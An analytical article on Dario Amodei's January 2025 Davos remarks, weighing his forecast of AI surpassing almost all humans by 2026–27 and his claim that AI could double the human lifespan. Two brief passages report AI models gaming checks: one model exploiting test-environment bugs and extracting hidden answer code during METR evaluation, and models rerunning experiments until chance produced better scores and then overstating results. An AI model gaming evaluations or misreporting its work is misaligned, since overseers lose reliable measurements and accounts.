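# Dario Amodei at Davos in January 2025: AI timelines, longer lives and chip controls

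## Where Amodei spoke at Davos and the terms he used

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude. In the week of 20 January 2025, he gave at least six interviews and talks in Davos, the Swiss town where the World Economic Forum gathers politicians and business leaders every January. He guessed that AI would outdo almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and he thought that such AI might double the human lifespan in five to ten years. He also warned that it could strengthen dictatorships, which was his main reason for wanting limits on chip sales to China.

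### Amodei and Anthropic in January 2025

Amodei came to AI from biophysics. His doctoral thesis at Princeton was about how networks of neurons behave together. He then worked at Stanford's medical school before moving to machine learning, first at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google Brain. He later became vice president of research at OpenAI and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, according to his host at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in March 2025. While at OpenAI, he also co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve as developers train them with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

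After leaving OpenAI, he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees. It is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. Its revenue rose about tenfold during 2024. McKay's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $2 Billion at a $60 Billion Valuation* put it at an annual rate of $875 million, below the company's target of $1 billion. Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand for Claude. Amodei said that week that the surge in demand had "overwhelmed our ability to provide the needed compute", according to Xinhua's *Anthropic to release a 'two-way' voice mode for Claude* (2025). Xinhua put the money raised to date at $13.7 billion and mentioned a reported loss of billions in the previous year.

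Amazon and Google were Anthropic's main corporate backers. Amazon had doubled its investment to $8 billion late in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to raise $2 billion in deal valuing AI startup* (2025). Amazon was also a supplier, and Anthropic was waiting for new data centers with Amazon's own chips so that it could loosen the usage limits on Claude. Two weeks before Davos, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Funding at $60 Billion Value* (2025) reported that the company was in advanced talks to raise another $2 billion in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. Investors in an earlier round in 2024 had valued the company at about $18 billion.

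At $60 billion, the new investors would be paying nearly seventy times a year's revenue. That price is hard to justify by the chatbot Anthropic was selling in January 2025, and makes sense only as a bet on what the models might become. A chief executive who predicts that they will soon outdo nearly everyone is therefore also arguing for the price, whether he means to or not. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, commented on a similar forecast by another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*. Willison tends to ignore such statements from labs that are raising money and trying to influence US policy at the same time, though he took Clark more seriously than most because he thinks highly of Clark's newsletter.

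In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had already explained why Anthropic had talked so little about the benefits of AI. One reason was that AI companies praising AI can sound like propagandists. Another was that he thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for talking up what you own. According to Clark, Anthropic then decided to be more forthright in 2025 about how fast powerful systems were arriving, and Amodei's remarks at Davos fit that plan.

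Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it does not show that they are false. He had published most of them three months earlier, and some of what he said in Davos was unwelcome news about jobs and the concentration of wealth. Those warnings don't rule out a commercial motive, since saying that a product may upend the economy is also a kind of advertisement for it. Guessing at his motives doesn't help much, so his arguments have to be judged on their merits.

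### Six appearances

- Monday 20 January, the TIME100 Davos Dinner. Sam Jacobs, the editor-in-chief of TIME, interviewed Amodei on stage, shortly after Donald Trump's second inauguration in Washington. As TIME reported, they discussed the limits that physics and human institutions would set on AI, the safety of AI coworkers, and job losses. Amodei also compared Elon Musk's fortune with John D. Rockefeller's, which he put at about 1.5% of US GDP, and feared that AI could make such concentration five or ten times more extreme.
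- Tuesday 21 January, the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, the paper's technology columnist, spoke with him at the Journal's own venue. Much of the conversation was about products, to judge by The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Anthropic's Race to Build a Smarter Claude and Human-Level AI* (2025) and by the longer account in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*: web access and voice for Claude, a new model within six months, and the "virtual collaborator", an AI office worker that would do tasks lasting hours or days and check in now and then. They also got on to chip controls and to how people would find meaning once AI did most things better.
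- Wednesday 22 January, Bloomberg News. The news of the day was Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to build data centers, which Trump had announced the day before. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says OpenAI's 'Stargate' Venture Seems 'Chaotic'*, Amodei wondered how much of the money was really committed. He was relaxed about Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's order on AI, which had made developers share safety test results with the government, and he hoped that Trump would keep Biden's chip restrictions.
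- By Wednesday 22 January, CNBC. Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether AI progress had hit a wall, what AGI meant, and who could still compete when only a few companies could afford enough chips. The exact day is uncertain. A written summary, Weights & Biases' *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*, went up on the 22nd, so the conversation took place by then, and the network released it as a podcast on the 24th.
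- Thursday 23 January, the Forum's own panel, "Technology in the World". Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, moderated. Beside Amodei sat Mark Rutte, the secretary-general of NATO; Marc Benioff of Salesforce; Ruth Porat of Alphabet and Google; Albert Bourla of Pfizer; and Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber. They covered drones, drug discovery, robotaxis, inequality, climate and democracy in about three quarters of an hour, which left each speaker a few minutes.
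- Day unknown, the Economist. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, interviewed him at Zurich House, a venue in Davos outside the official program. Economist Impact organized the session and Zurich Insurance paid for it. The insurer posted the video on 29 January as Zurich's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025), and gave the subjects as AI models, American leadership, export controls, energy use and "living to 150".

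### The surviving records

Recordings exist of the Journal, CNBC, Economist and Forum sessions. CNBC's *Squawk Pod Reports from Davos* (2025) is a podcast of thirteen and a half minutes, and Amodei comes in just before the five-minute mark. The TIME dinner and the Bloomberg interview are accessible only through news reports with selected quotations, so the questions and the surrounding sentences are mostly missing.

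The panel is the easiest session to quote because a full transcript is online, in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025). Software made the transcript, and it needs some care because some remarks appear under the wrong name. Thompson is credited with the opening of Amodei's first answer, about his ten years in the field, and with the end of the same answer, about making real Benioff's idea of managers who run digital workers as well as human ones. Part of Porat's account of having had cancer is also credited to Thompson. The transcript also has Thompson saying that "Dario" just spoke of 15 or 20 years, which could mislead someone looking for Amodei's timelines, since the speaker was Dara Khosrowshahi, talking about self-driving cars.

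The transcript does attribute the forecast and the lifespan claim to Amodei, and the vocabulary in that part of his answer closely matches his essay, so a serious transcription error there is unlikely. Readers can check the exact wording in the 48-minute video on the World Economic Forum's *Technology in the World* page.

### Why Amodei avoids "AGI"

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches humans across most tasks. Amodei dislikes the term. On CNBC he treated it as largely a marketing term, according to a paraphrase by Weights & Biases. At the TIME dinner he complained that it brings science fiction to mind. He had made both points in a footnote to his essay, where he called the term imprecise and said it had picked up "sci-fi baggage and hype". He proposed "powerful AI" instead, or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", which did not catch on.

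Many others also find the term AGI imprecise. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that experts disagree on both what AGI means and how to measure it, and that some critics call it little more than marketing. Helen Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless* best explains why this became a practical problem. The vagueness did little harm while every AI system was far from meeting any definition, because the word still indicated a rough direction. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so two people can use the word in one conversation and mean entirely different things. Toner dates the problem to the first ChatGPT in 2022, which was below human level in most ways but clearly "general" in a sense that earlier systems were not.

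"Powerful AI" has an advantage over "AGI" because Amodei wrote down what he meant by it. His vocabulary may still be just as promotional, since his other favorite phrase, "country of geniuses in a datacenter", is not a sober one.

### Powerful AI, as the essay defines it

*Machines of Loving Grace* takes its title from a poem by Richard Brautigan. In it Amodei sketches what could go right with AI in five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He offers his predictions as educated guesses that could easily be wrong, and he would have liked a group of specialists to write a better version. He says powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he sets that question aside and asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrives. Those years begin when AI meets his definition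 of "powerful."

Powerful AI in this sense is a model, probably similar in form to the language models of 2024, with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every channel open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
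3. It can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for itself.
5. The computers used in its training can afterward run millions of copies of it, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
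6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

Amodei summarizes all six as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems in many domains, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He grants that researchers dispute whether a single general ability exists.

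Amodei based the speed figure on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. He based the number of copies on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. At the low end, a million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people. He adds that slow software and the slow physical world could hold the copies back. This is his main concern in the rest of the essay, where he asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra progress more intelligence brings when experiments or laws limit the pace.

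Amodei used both terms again in "The Adolescence of Technology", a follow-up essay about the dangers of AI that Fortune covered in January 2026.

At Davos, though, he often replaced the Nobel Prize standard with a looser one, AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything. Whether his forecast came true depends a good deal on which standard is used. A system could write and program better than 99 people in 100 and still be far below the level of a Nobel laureate in chemistry. "Almost everything" might also seem to include physical work such as plumbing and nursing, while powerful AI does not need a body.

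## The forecast that AI would surpass almost all humans by 2026 or 2027

Amodei gave a date for this forecast at least four times between Tuesday and Thursday of that week. He set a higher bar for the AI in some versions than in others, and how confident he sounded also varied.

### The wordings and their deadlines

He was vaguest with the Journal on Tuesday. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans"* quotes him at length. He said he didn't know whether 2027 would be the year AI became better than almost all humans at almost everything, and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". AI would "eventually" be better than all humans at everything, "even robotics". The Decoder quotes another part of the interview, in which he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually overtake people at almost everything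 in the next two or three years.

On Thursday's panel, Amodei said his "guess" was that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, though he was "still not certain of it". Later in the session, while talking about dictatorships, he mentioned the country of geniuses in a datacenter, "which I think we will likely have in two to three years", according to Digital Watch's transcript.

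| Occasion | What he forecast | How sure he sounded | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal, 21 January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | "I don't know if it'll be 2027" | None fixed, but not long after 2027 |
| Journal, same interview | Gradually better than people at almost everything | "relatively confident" | January 2028 |
| Panel, 23 January 2025 | Broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | "my guess" | End of 2027 |
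| Panel, later | A country of geniuses in a datacenter | "likely" | January 2028 |

The last row is odd because a "country of geniuses" is a much harder target than AI that surpasses almost all humans, yet Amodei used firmer wording for it and gave almost the same date. Perhaps he expected one to follow the other within weeks, but more probably he was speaking off the cuff and treated the two as the same thing.

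Headline writers removed most of the doubt from Amodei's forecast. Fanatical Futurist (2025) announced that AI "will surpass all humans by 2027", dropping "almost" and presenting a possibility as a certainty. ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* put "AI smarter than humans as of 2027" in quotation marks, as if he had said it. Windows Central's headline put AI passing people at "even robotics" within three years, although the quotation below it places robotics later, without a date. The Ars Technica version reposted as Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* kept the most doubt, with "could" and "shortly after 2027".

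Like the press, Anthropic was inconsistent about the forecast. In a statement on the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Amodei wrote that the country of geniuses was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. In March, the company told the White House in its advice on AI policy that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the blog post introducing that advice, it wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this view to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is far less definite. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out the mismatch in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant a probability above 50% or one closer to 25%.

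### The curve behind the forecast

Amodei argued for the forecast in about a minute on the panel. He said he had watched the same curve for ten years, and that he and his co-founders had been among the first to document it as scaling laws. Models were now starting to match PhD students in areas like mathematics, programming and biology, he said, which had made him more confident over the previous three to six months.

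The scaling laws paper that he co-wrote at OpenAI in 2020 is about a quantity called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss L falls as a power of the computing power C used in training, roughly

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase cuts it by some 11%. The regularity held over many orders of magnitude, which is why developers were willing to spend so much on the next model.

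On its own, though, the formula describes diminishing returns, and it doesn't measure ability in mathematics or biology. When Amodei told the panel that "exponentials kind of start slow and very quickly pick up speed", he must have had something else in mind as well. In January 2025, developers were multiplying their computing power every year, and useful abilities were improving quickly while the loss fell slowly. But people observe the link between loss and abilities only after the fact, and no scaling law gives the year in which a model will become good at biology.

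Another, newer reason for confidence was the "reasoning" models OpenAI had introduced in late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Amodei told the Journal that this wasn't a totally new method. He said that reinforcement learning, which is training by rewarding successful attempts, naturally makes a model "think and reflect more." If he was right, these models continued the trend observed over the previous ten years, and that trend was a better guide to their future progress than it would be if reasoning were a separate invention.

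The weakest step in the forecast is from PhD-level test results to "almost all things". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains why. Test designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than compare either with a person at work. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and mathematics and programming are among the easiest. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. Even for a PhD student, answering exam questions well doesn't show the ability to write a thesis, which takes years and has no answer key.

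The curve therefore supported the claim that AI would soon be much better far more strongly than the claim that it would surpass almost all humans, or do so by a particular year. This does not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Objections

Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber, who spoke just before Amodei on the panel, expected a "very long hybrid road" on which human and robot drivers would share the work, with the enormous effects 15 or 20 years off. Amodei agreed, replying that the physical world and human institutions would do most to hold back the benefits of AI, and he gave self-driving cars as an example. Digital Watch's summary lists the exchange as a disagreement about when AI reaches human level, but Khosrowshahi was estimating how long it takes to replace a world of cars and drivers, while Amodei was estimating what a model could do. Ruth Porat's remark that Google's sister company Waymo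 was already "meaningfully safer" than human drivers fits that distinction, since the cars could drive themselves in some cities long before there was a large fleet of them. The forecast could therefore come true without most people noticing much change on the street.

At Davos a year later, in January 2026, two prominent researchers still doubted the dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave roughly even odds of human-level AI by the end of the decade. He expected code and mathematics to come first because a computer can check the answers, while ideas in chemistry have to be tested by experiment. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models won't reach human-level AI because the physical world is much harder to predict than text. Amodei answered the slower timelines by arguing that AI doesn't have to master every science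 first, because progress will accelerate once models write the code and do much of the research for their successors.

Greenblatt had already examined that reply in detail. To make "powerful AI" testable, he reasoned that such a system should be able to run AI research with almost no human help, do nearly all the remote research work of most individual companies in most scientific fields, and handle the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. By his test, Anthropic's forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

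Greenblatt's main evidence was a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt extended the trend to the end of 2026 and got about 16 hours, or 3 hours if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. He then worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027 and got milestones far above the trend. AI would need to complete most two-week engineering tasks inside an AI company by June 2026 and most tasks of many months by September, then take over all research engineering by December.

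AI might close the gap by speeding up its own development, but Greenblatt thought this effect would come later than people at Anthropic supposed. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as productive, AI progress might be only about 70% faster. He also expected that once AI "can do many extremely impressive things", a long tail of awkward skills would remain before full automation. The counterargument he took most seriously was that AI could barely do multi-step programming eighteen months earlier, so the trend was short and might be weak evidence.

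Greenblatt's 6% estimate is for early 2027, the date Anthropic gave in March 2025, while Amodei's guess on the panel allows until the end of 2027. The later deadline deserves better odds, though probably not very good ones. Greenblatt said he would put only 25% on powerful AI by mid-2028, even if AI kept to the fast schedule through June 2026.

### The virtual collaborator as an early test

Amodei also made a shorter-term prediction in Davos, about the virtual collaborator. It was to work for hours or days at a time, writing, testing and deploying code, writing documents, and messaging coworkers on Slack and by email. He told the Journal that he suspected, but was "not promising", that a very strong version would come in 2025, perhaps in the first half.

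Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run a programmer's files, in February 2025. It opened the tool to everyone in May, when it also released a new model, Claude Opus 4. Something of the sort therefore arrived in the first half of the year, but for programmers rather than office workers in general. METR found that Opus 4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 80 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, the equivalent figure was nearly five hours. At even odds of success, "hours" was therefore about right by the end of 2025, but "days" was still too long.

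AI sped up work less than the length of the tasks it could do might suggest. Anthropic's own staff reported that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster in the autumn of 2025, according to Greenblatt, although Claude was writing a large share of their code. Amodei had predicted in March that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't happened, but cautioned that lines of code are a poor measure of anything useful. By January 2026, the head of Claude Code hadn't written any code himself for two months and only edited and reviewed Claude's, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), a secondhand summary of a Bloomberg interview.

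The office version took longer to arrive. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes how Asana, a project-management software company, runs Claude agents as teammates with defined roles and a shared memory. That is close to what Amodei described in Davos, but it dates from September 2026 and it is marketing. An OpenAI test result is a better measure. GPT-6 Astra, also from September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on an ordinary computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. An assistant that failed more than a quarter of such tasks would need checking more often than "every once in a while".

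I would call that a hit for programming and a miss, by a year or more, for everything else he listed.

### The forecast in December 2026

As of December 2026, nobody can settle the question with METR's measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. For example, it exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of how long a task it can handle depends heavily on how the testers count those attempts. The other evidence is more scattered and supports different conclusions depending on which of Amodei's standards one applies.

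In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI, asked nearly the same question as the panel about Anthropic's newest public model. He asked whether it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His answer was "almost", because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

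Epoch AI's staff set a stricter test. They gave models their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it as they would a colleague's. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, as Hong and colleagues report. In November Epoch tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for an employee. But Epoch's employees are specialists, while Amodei compared AI with almost all humans. Most people would also fail as research planners at Epoch, so these results are weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem.

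Physical work is stronger evidence against the forecast. Mollick excludes it from his definition, along with dealing with other people, and points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", but that is far from cooking in a restaurant or rewiring a house. The forecast is plainly unfulfilled if "almost all things" includes such work, but close to fulfilled, with almost 13 months left, if it means work on a computer. Amodei probably meant the second, since he left robotics for "eventually" when he spoke to the Journal.

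The essay defines powerful AI as a system that beats Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. The case that AI meets this definition is strongest in mathematics and physics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, according to Latent Space. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes.

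The best evidence about AI working alone is an experiment in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). It repeated a project from September, when dozens of Claude agents and one researcher took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check line by line. This time 1,000 agents did it in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent led and 999 helped, and they shared notes and claimed tasks through a database. This is the kind of huge, easily checked software project that Greenblatt's fast schedule had AI completing from scratch in about October or November 2026. However, the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the September run, and Andrew Wiles had found the proof itself three decades earlier.

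Models did much worse on research without a known answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the published method in training, did not fully match it either. Although Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and the test doesn't cover the models of November, a country of geniuses should not find this task hard.

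The copies also don't yet work together like citizens of a country. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such systems as "still in their infancy". Agents cooperate well when one treats another as a tool, but struggle when they interact as peers with their own goals. The Fermat team avoided much of this problem by having a clear hierarchy and a proof checker.

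So AI does not meet the essay's definition in December 2026. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI was here, while his colleague Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space. Pachocki's description is more modest and fits Epoch's results better.

Amodei has kept to his dates. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. That again puts January 2028 at the near end of his range, as in Davos. By September he was worried about the speed of progress, and told CBS News that the exponential growth of AI was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). If the industry did slow down, his forecast would be more likely to miss its deadline.

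## The claim that AI could double the human lifespan

On Thursday's panel, right after his forecast for 2026 or 2027, Amodei guessed that AI could bring 100 years of progress in areas like biology within five or ten years, "if we really get this AI stuff right". He thought human researchers might well double the human lifespan in a century, an idea he called "not at all crazy", so with AI the doubling might come in five to ten years. He said this was "not a very exact science", according to Digital Watch's transcript.

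### The steps of the argument

Written out, the claim has four steps:

1. Powerful AI arrives.
2. It produces 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which Amodei's essay calls the "compressed 21st century".
3. A century of biology without AI would have doubled the human lifespan.
4. The doubling therefore comes 5 to 10 years after powerful AI.

Most of the essay's biology section defends the speed-up. Amodei argues much less for his view of what a century of biology without AI would achieve, and that is the weaker part of his case.

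Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* changes his "may" to "will" and counts the decade from the present. In the essay, Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI. His dates of 2026 or 2027 for that arrival would put the doubling between about 2031 and 2037. AI still falls short of his definition in December 2026, so the earliest date is now about 2032.

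Amodei may have sounded more certain in his interview with the Economist. The title of online notes on the interview, *I would bet even odds that by 2037*, gives a 150-year lifespan a 50% chance, but the notes paraphrase him as saying only that it is possible.

Doubling the human lifespan would be hard in rich countries. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, a demographic analysis, puts life expectancy in high-income countries in 2023 at 83.7 years for women and 78.5 for men. Doubling those figures gives about 167 years for women and 157 for men. Amodei starts from 75 years and doubles it to 150. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122.

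Nobody could confirm within a decade that people live twice as long, because someone who is 80 in 2037 can't turn 160 before 2117. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the lifespan within his window and not know it yet. Published life expectancy could in principle rise faster, because statisticians calculate it from a single year's death rates at each age. But nobody is alive at 130, so they would have to guess the death rates at the ages that matter for this claim. By 2037 there could be, at most, a set of treatments and some good reasons to expect them to work.

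### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are little use once the planes run out. Amodei takes the example from economics and applies it to intelligence. Even a country of geniuses would at some point be waiting for something other than a good idea, and he lists five things it might wait for:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people take years or decades.
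- **Data.** Biologists have plenty of it, but little that isolates one effect from thousands of others. Amodei once measured proteins for a living, and his measurements didn't show which kind of cell a protein came from.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Human metabolism is so entangled that it is hard to change one part predictably, and some systems are chaotic enough to defeat any forecaster.
- **Human constraints.** These include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behavior of governments.
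- **Physical laws.** These are the only absolute limits on the list.

The other limits can loosen with time. A clever enough biologist might learn from cells in a dish what used to take a live animal, or help redesign the trial system. Amodei therefore expects AI to be heavily constrained at first and gradually find ways around the limits.

He still expects AI to make biology at least ten times faster. He pictures a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to run them and invents new methods, as well as analyzing data. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things. If AI made these discoveries ten times as frequent, he thinks most advances in medicine would follow.

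Amodei argues from history that more intelligence would multiply these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. And many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a million copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

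Amodei stops at a tenfold speedup because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and because even very intelligent scientists must repeat experiments and rebuild instruments a certain number of times. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in a single year.

The CRISPR example is good, but it looks stronger in hindsight, when anyone can see which neglected idea deserved attention. It is much harder to count the neglected ideas that looked just as promising and led nowhere, and a virtual biologist would have to test those too. The same few people may also keep succeeding partly because success brings them money and good students.

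Other readers found Amodei too cautious. In a forum discussion of his essay, one commenter asked how he could be confident that nobody would get around the bottlenecks, when AI might put far more thought into a problem than all of civilization has. Another suggested that humanlike robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than people do. In a footnote, Amodei grants that AI will probably build better AI, but he expects the other limits to reduce the effect.

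### The years a drug spends in trials

Albert Bourla of Pfizer gave the panel the example of antibody-drug conjugates, a type of cancer drug he compared to a guided missile. An antibody finds a protein that is more common on cancer cells than on healthy ones and delivers a poison there. Bourla said AI was cutting both the search for such a protein and the design of the antibody from years to months. The transcript then attributes to the moderator a remark that ten years of work on these drugs now takes 18 months, but the remark sounds like Bourla's.

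Everything Bourla described happens before the first patient takes the drug. Suppose, as an illustration, that a drug takes 10 years, of which discovery takes 4. If AI cuts discovery to 6 months, the total falls only to 6.5 years. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.4 and s is 8, so the overall speed-up is about 1.5. Even instant discovery would leave 6 years of testing and approval, so a tenfold speed-up would also require shorter trials.

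Amodei expects clinical trials to get faster. On the panel, he predicted that early-stage trials would do the job of late-stage ones, that laboratory tests on cells would do the job of early trials, and that simulation would take over more and more of the work. In the essay, he adds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting so small a benefit takes a huge study. His reasoning is statistically sound, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. He thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough, with many drugs in development at once.

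Running projects in parallel answers part of the objection, since a thousand new drugs in a decade would be remarkable even if each took 6.5 years. It doesn't help when one drug has to build on the results of another, because ten years at that pace allows only one generation of drugs and the start of a second. The COVID vaccines are also a favorable example. People were catching the disease every day, so a trial could count infections within months, whereas a trial of a drug against aging has no such quick result to count.

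Trials showed little sign of getting shorter by late 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November, still gives one to four years for phase 3, the large final trial. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, so about 6 or 7 in every 100 pass all three. As of October, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts, because its discoverers used physics-based simulation along with machine learning. One earlier AI candidate dropped out in phase 1 and another failed in phase 2.

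Wu (2026) reports in *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding* that Enveda, which uses AI to search plants and microbes for drugs, also has three candidates in human testing for immune diseases and obesity. None of this refutes Amodei, because the ten years he describes have not begun and the drugs now in trials came from much weaker AI than he has in mind. But the tenfold speed-up he predicts still rests on his reasoning, and no approved drug yet supports it.

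### The appeal to the twentieth century

Amodei's argument that a century of progress in biology would double the human lifespan rests mostly on extrapolating a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes him as saying that another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". He admits that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood and that slowing aging is a different problem. He still defends the extrapolation in a footnote, arguing that any smooth trend in something complex is a sum of very different parts, so scientists would probably find a way to continue it.

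That defense works for computer chips, where one technique has often replaced another just as it ran out. It works badly here because life expectancy is an average, and early deaths lower it. If one newborn in five dies in infancy and the rest live to 65, life expectancy is about 52. Saving every infant raises it to 65, though no adult lives longer. A country can make this gain only once, and the richest countries have nearly finished making it. Peter Attia MD, a physician's website on longevity, reports an estimate that preventing every death before the age of 50 would add only 1 to 1.5 years.

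Other figures also look less like a doubling. In the United States, life expectancy rose by two thirds over the century, from about 47 to about 78. The pace in rich countries is usually given as about three years per decade, which would raise a life expectancy of 80 to 110 after a century. Reaching 150 would require life expectancy to multiply each century instead of rising by a fixed number of years, and Amodei gives no reason to assume that. Women's life expectancy in South Asia did nearly double between 1950 and 2023, from 38.8 to 72.4 years, but the region was catching up with countries that had already made these gains.

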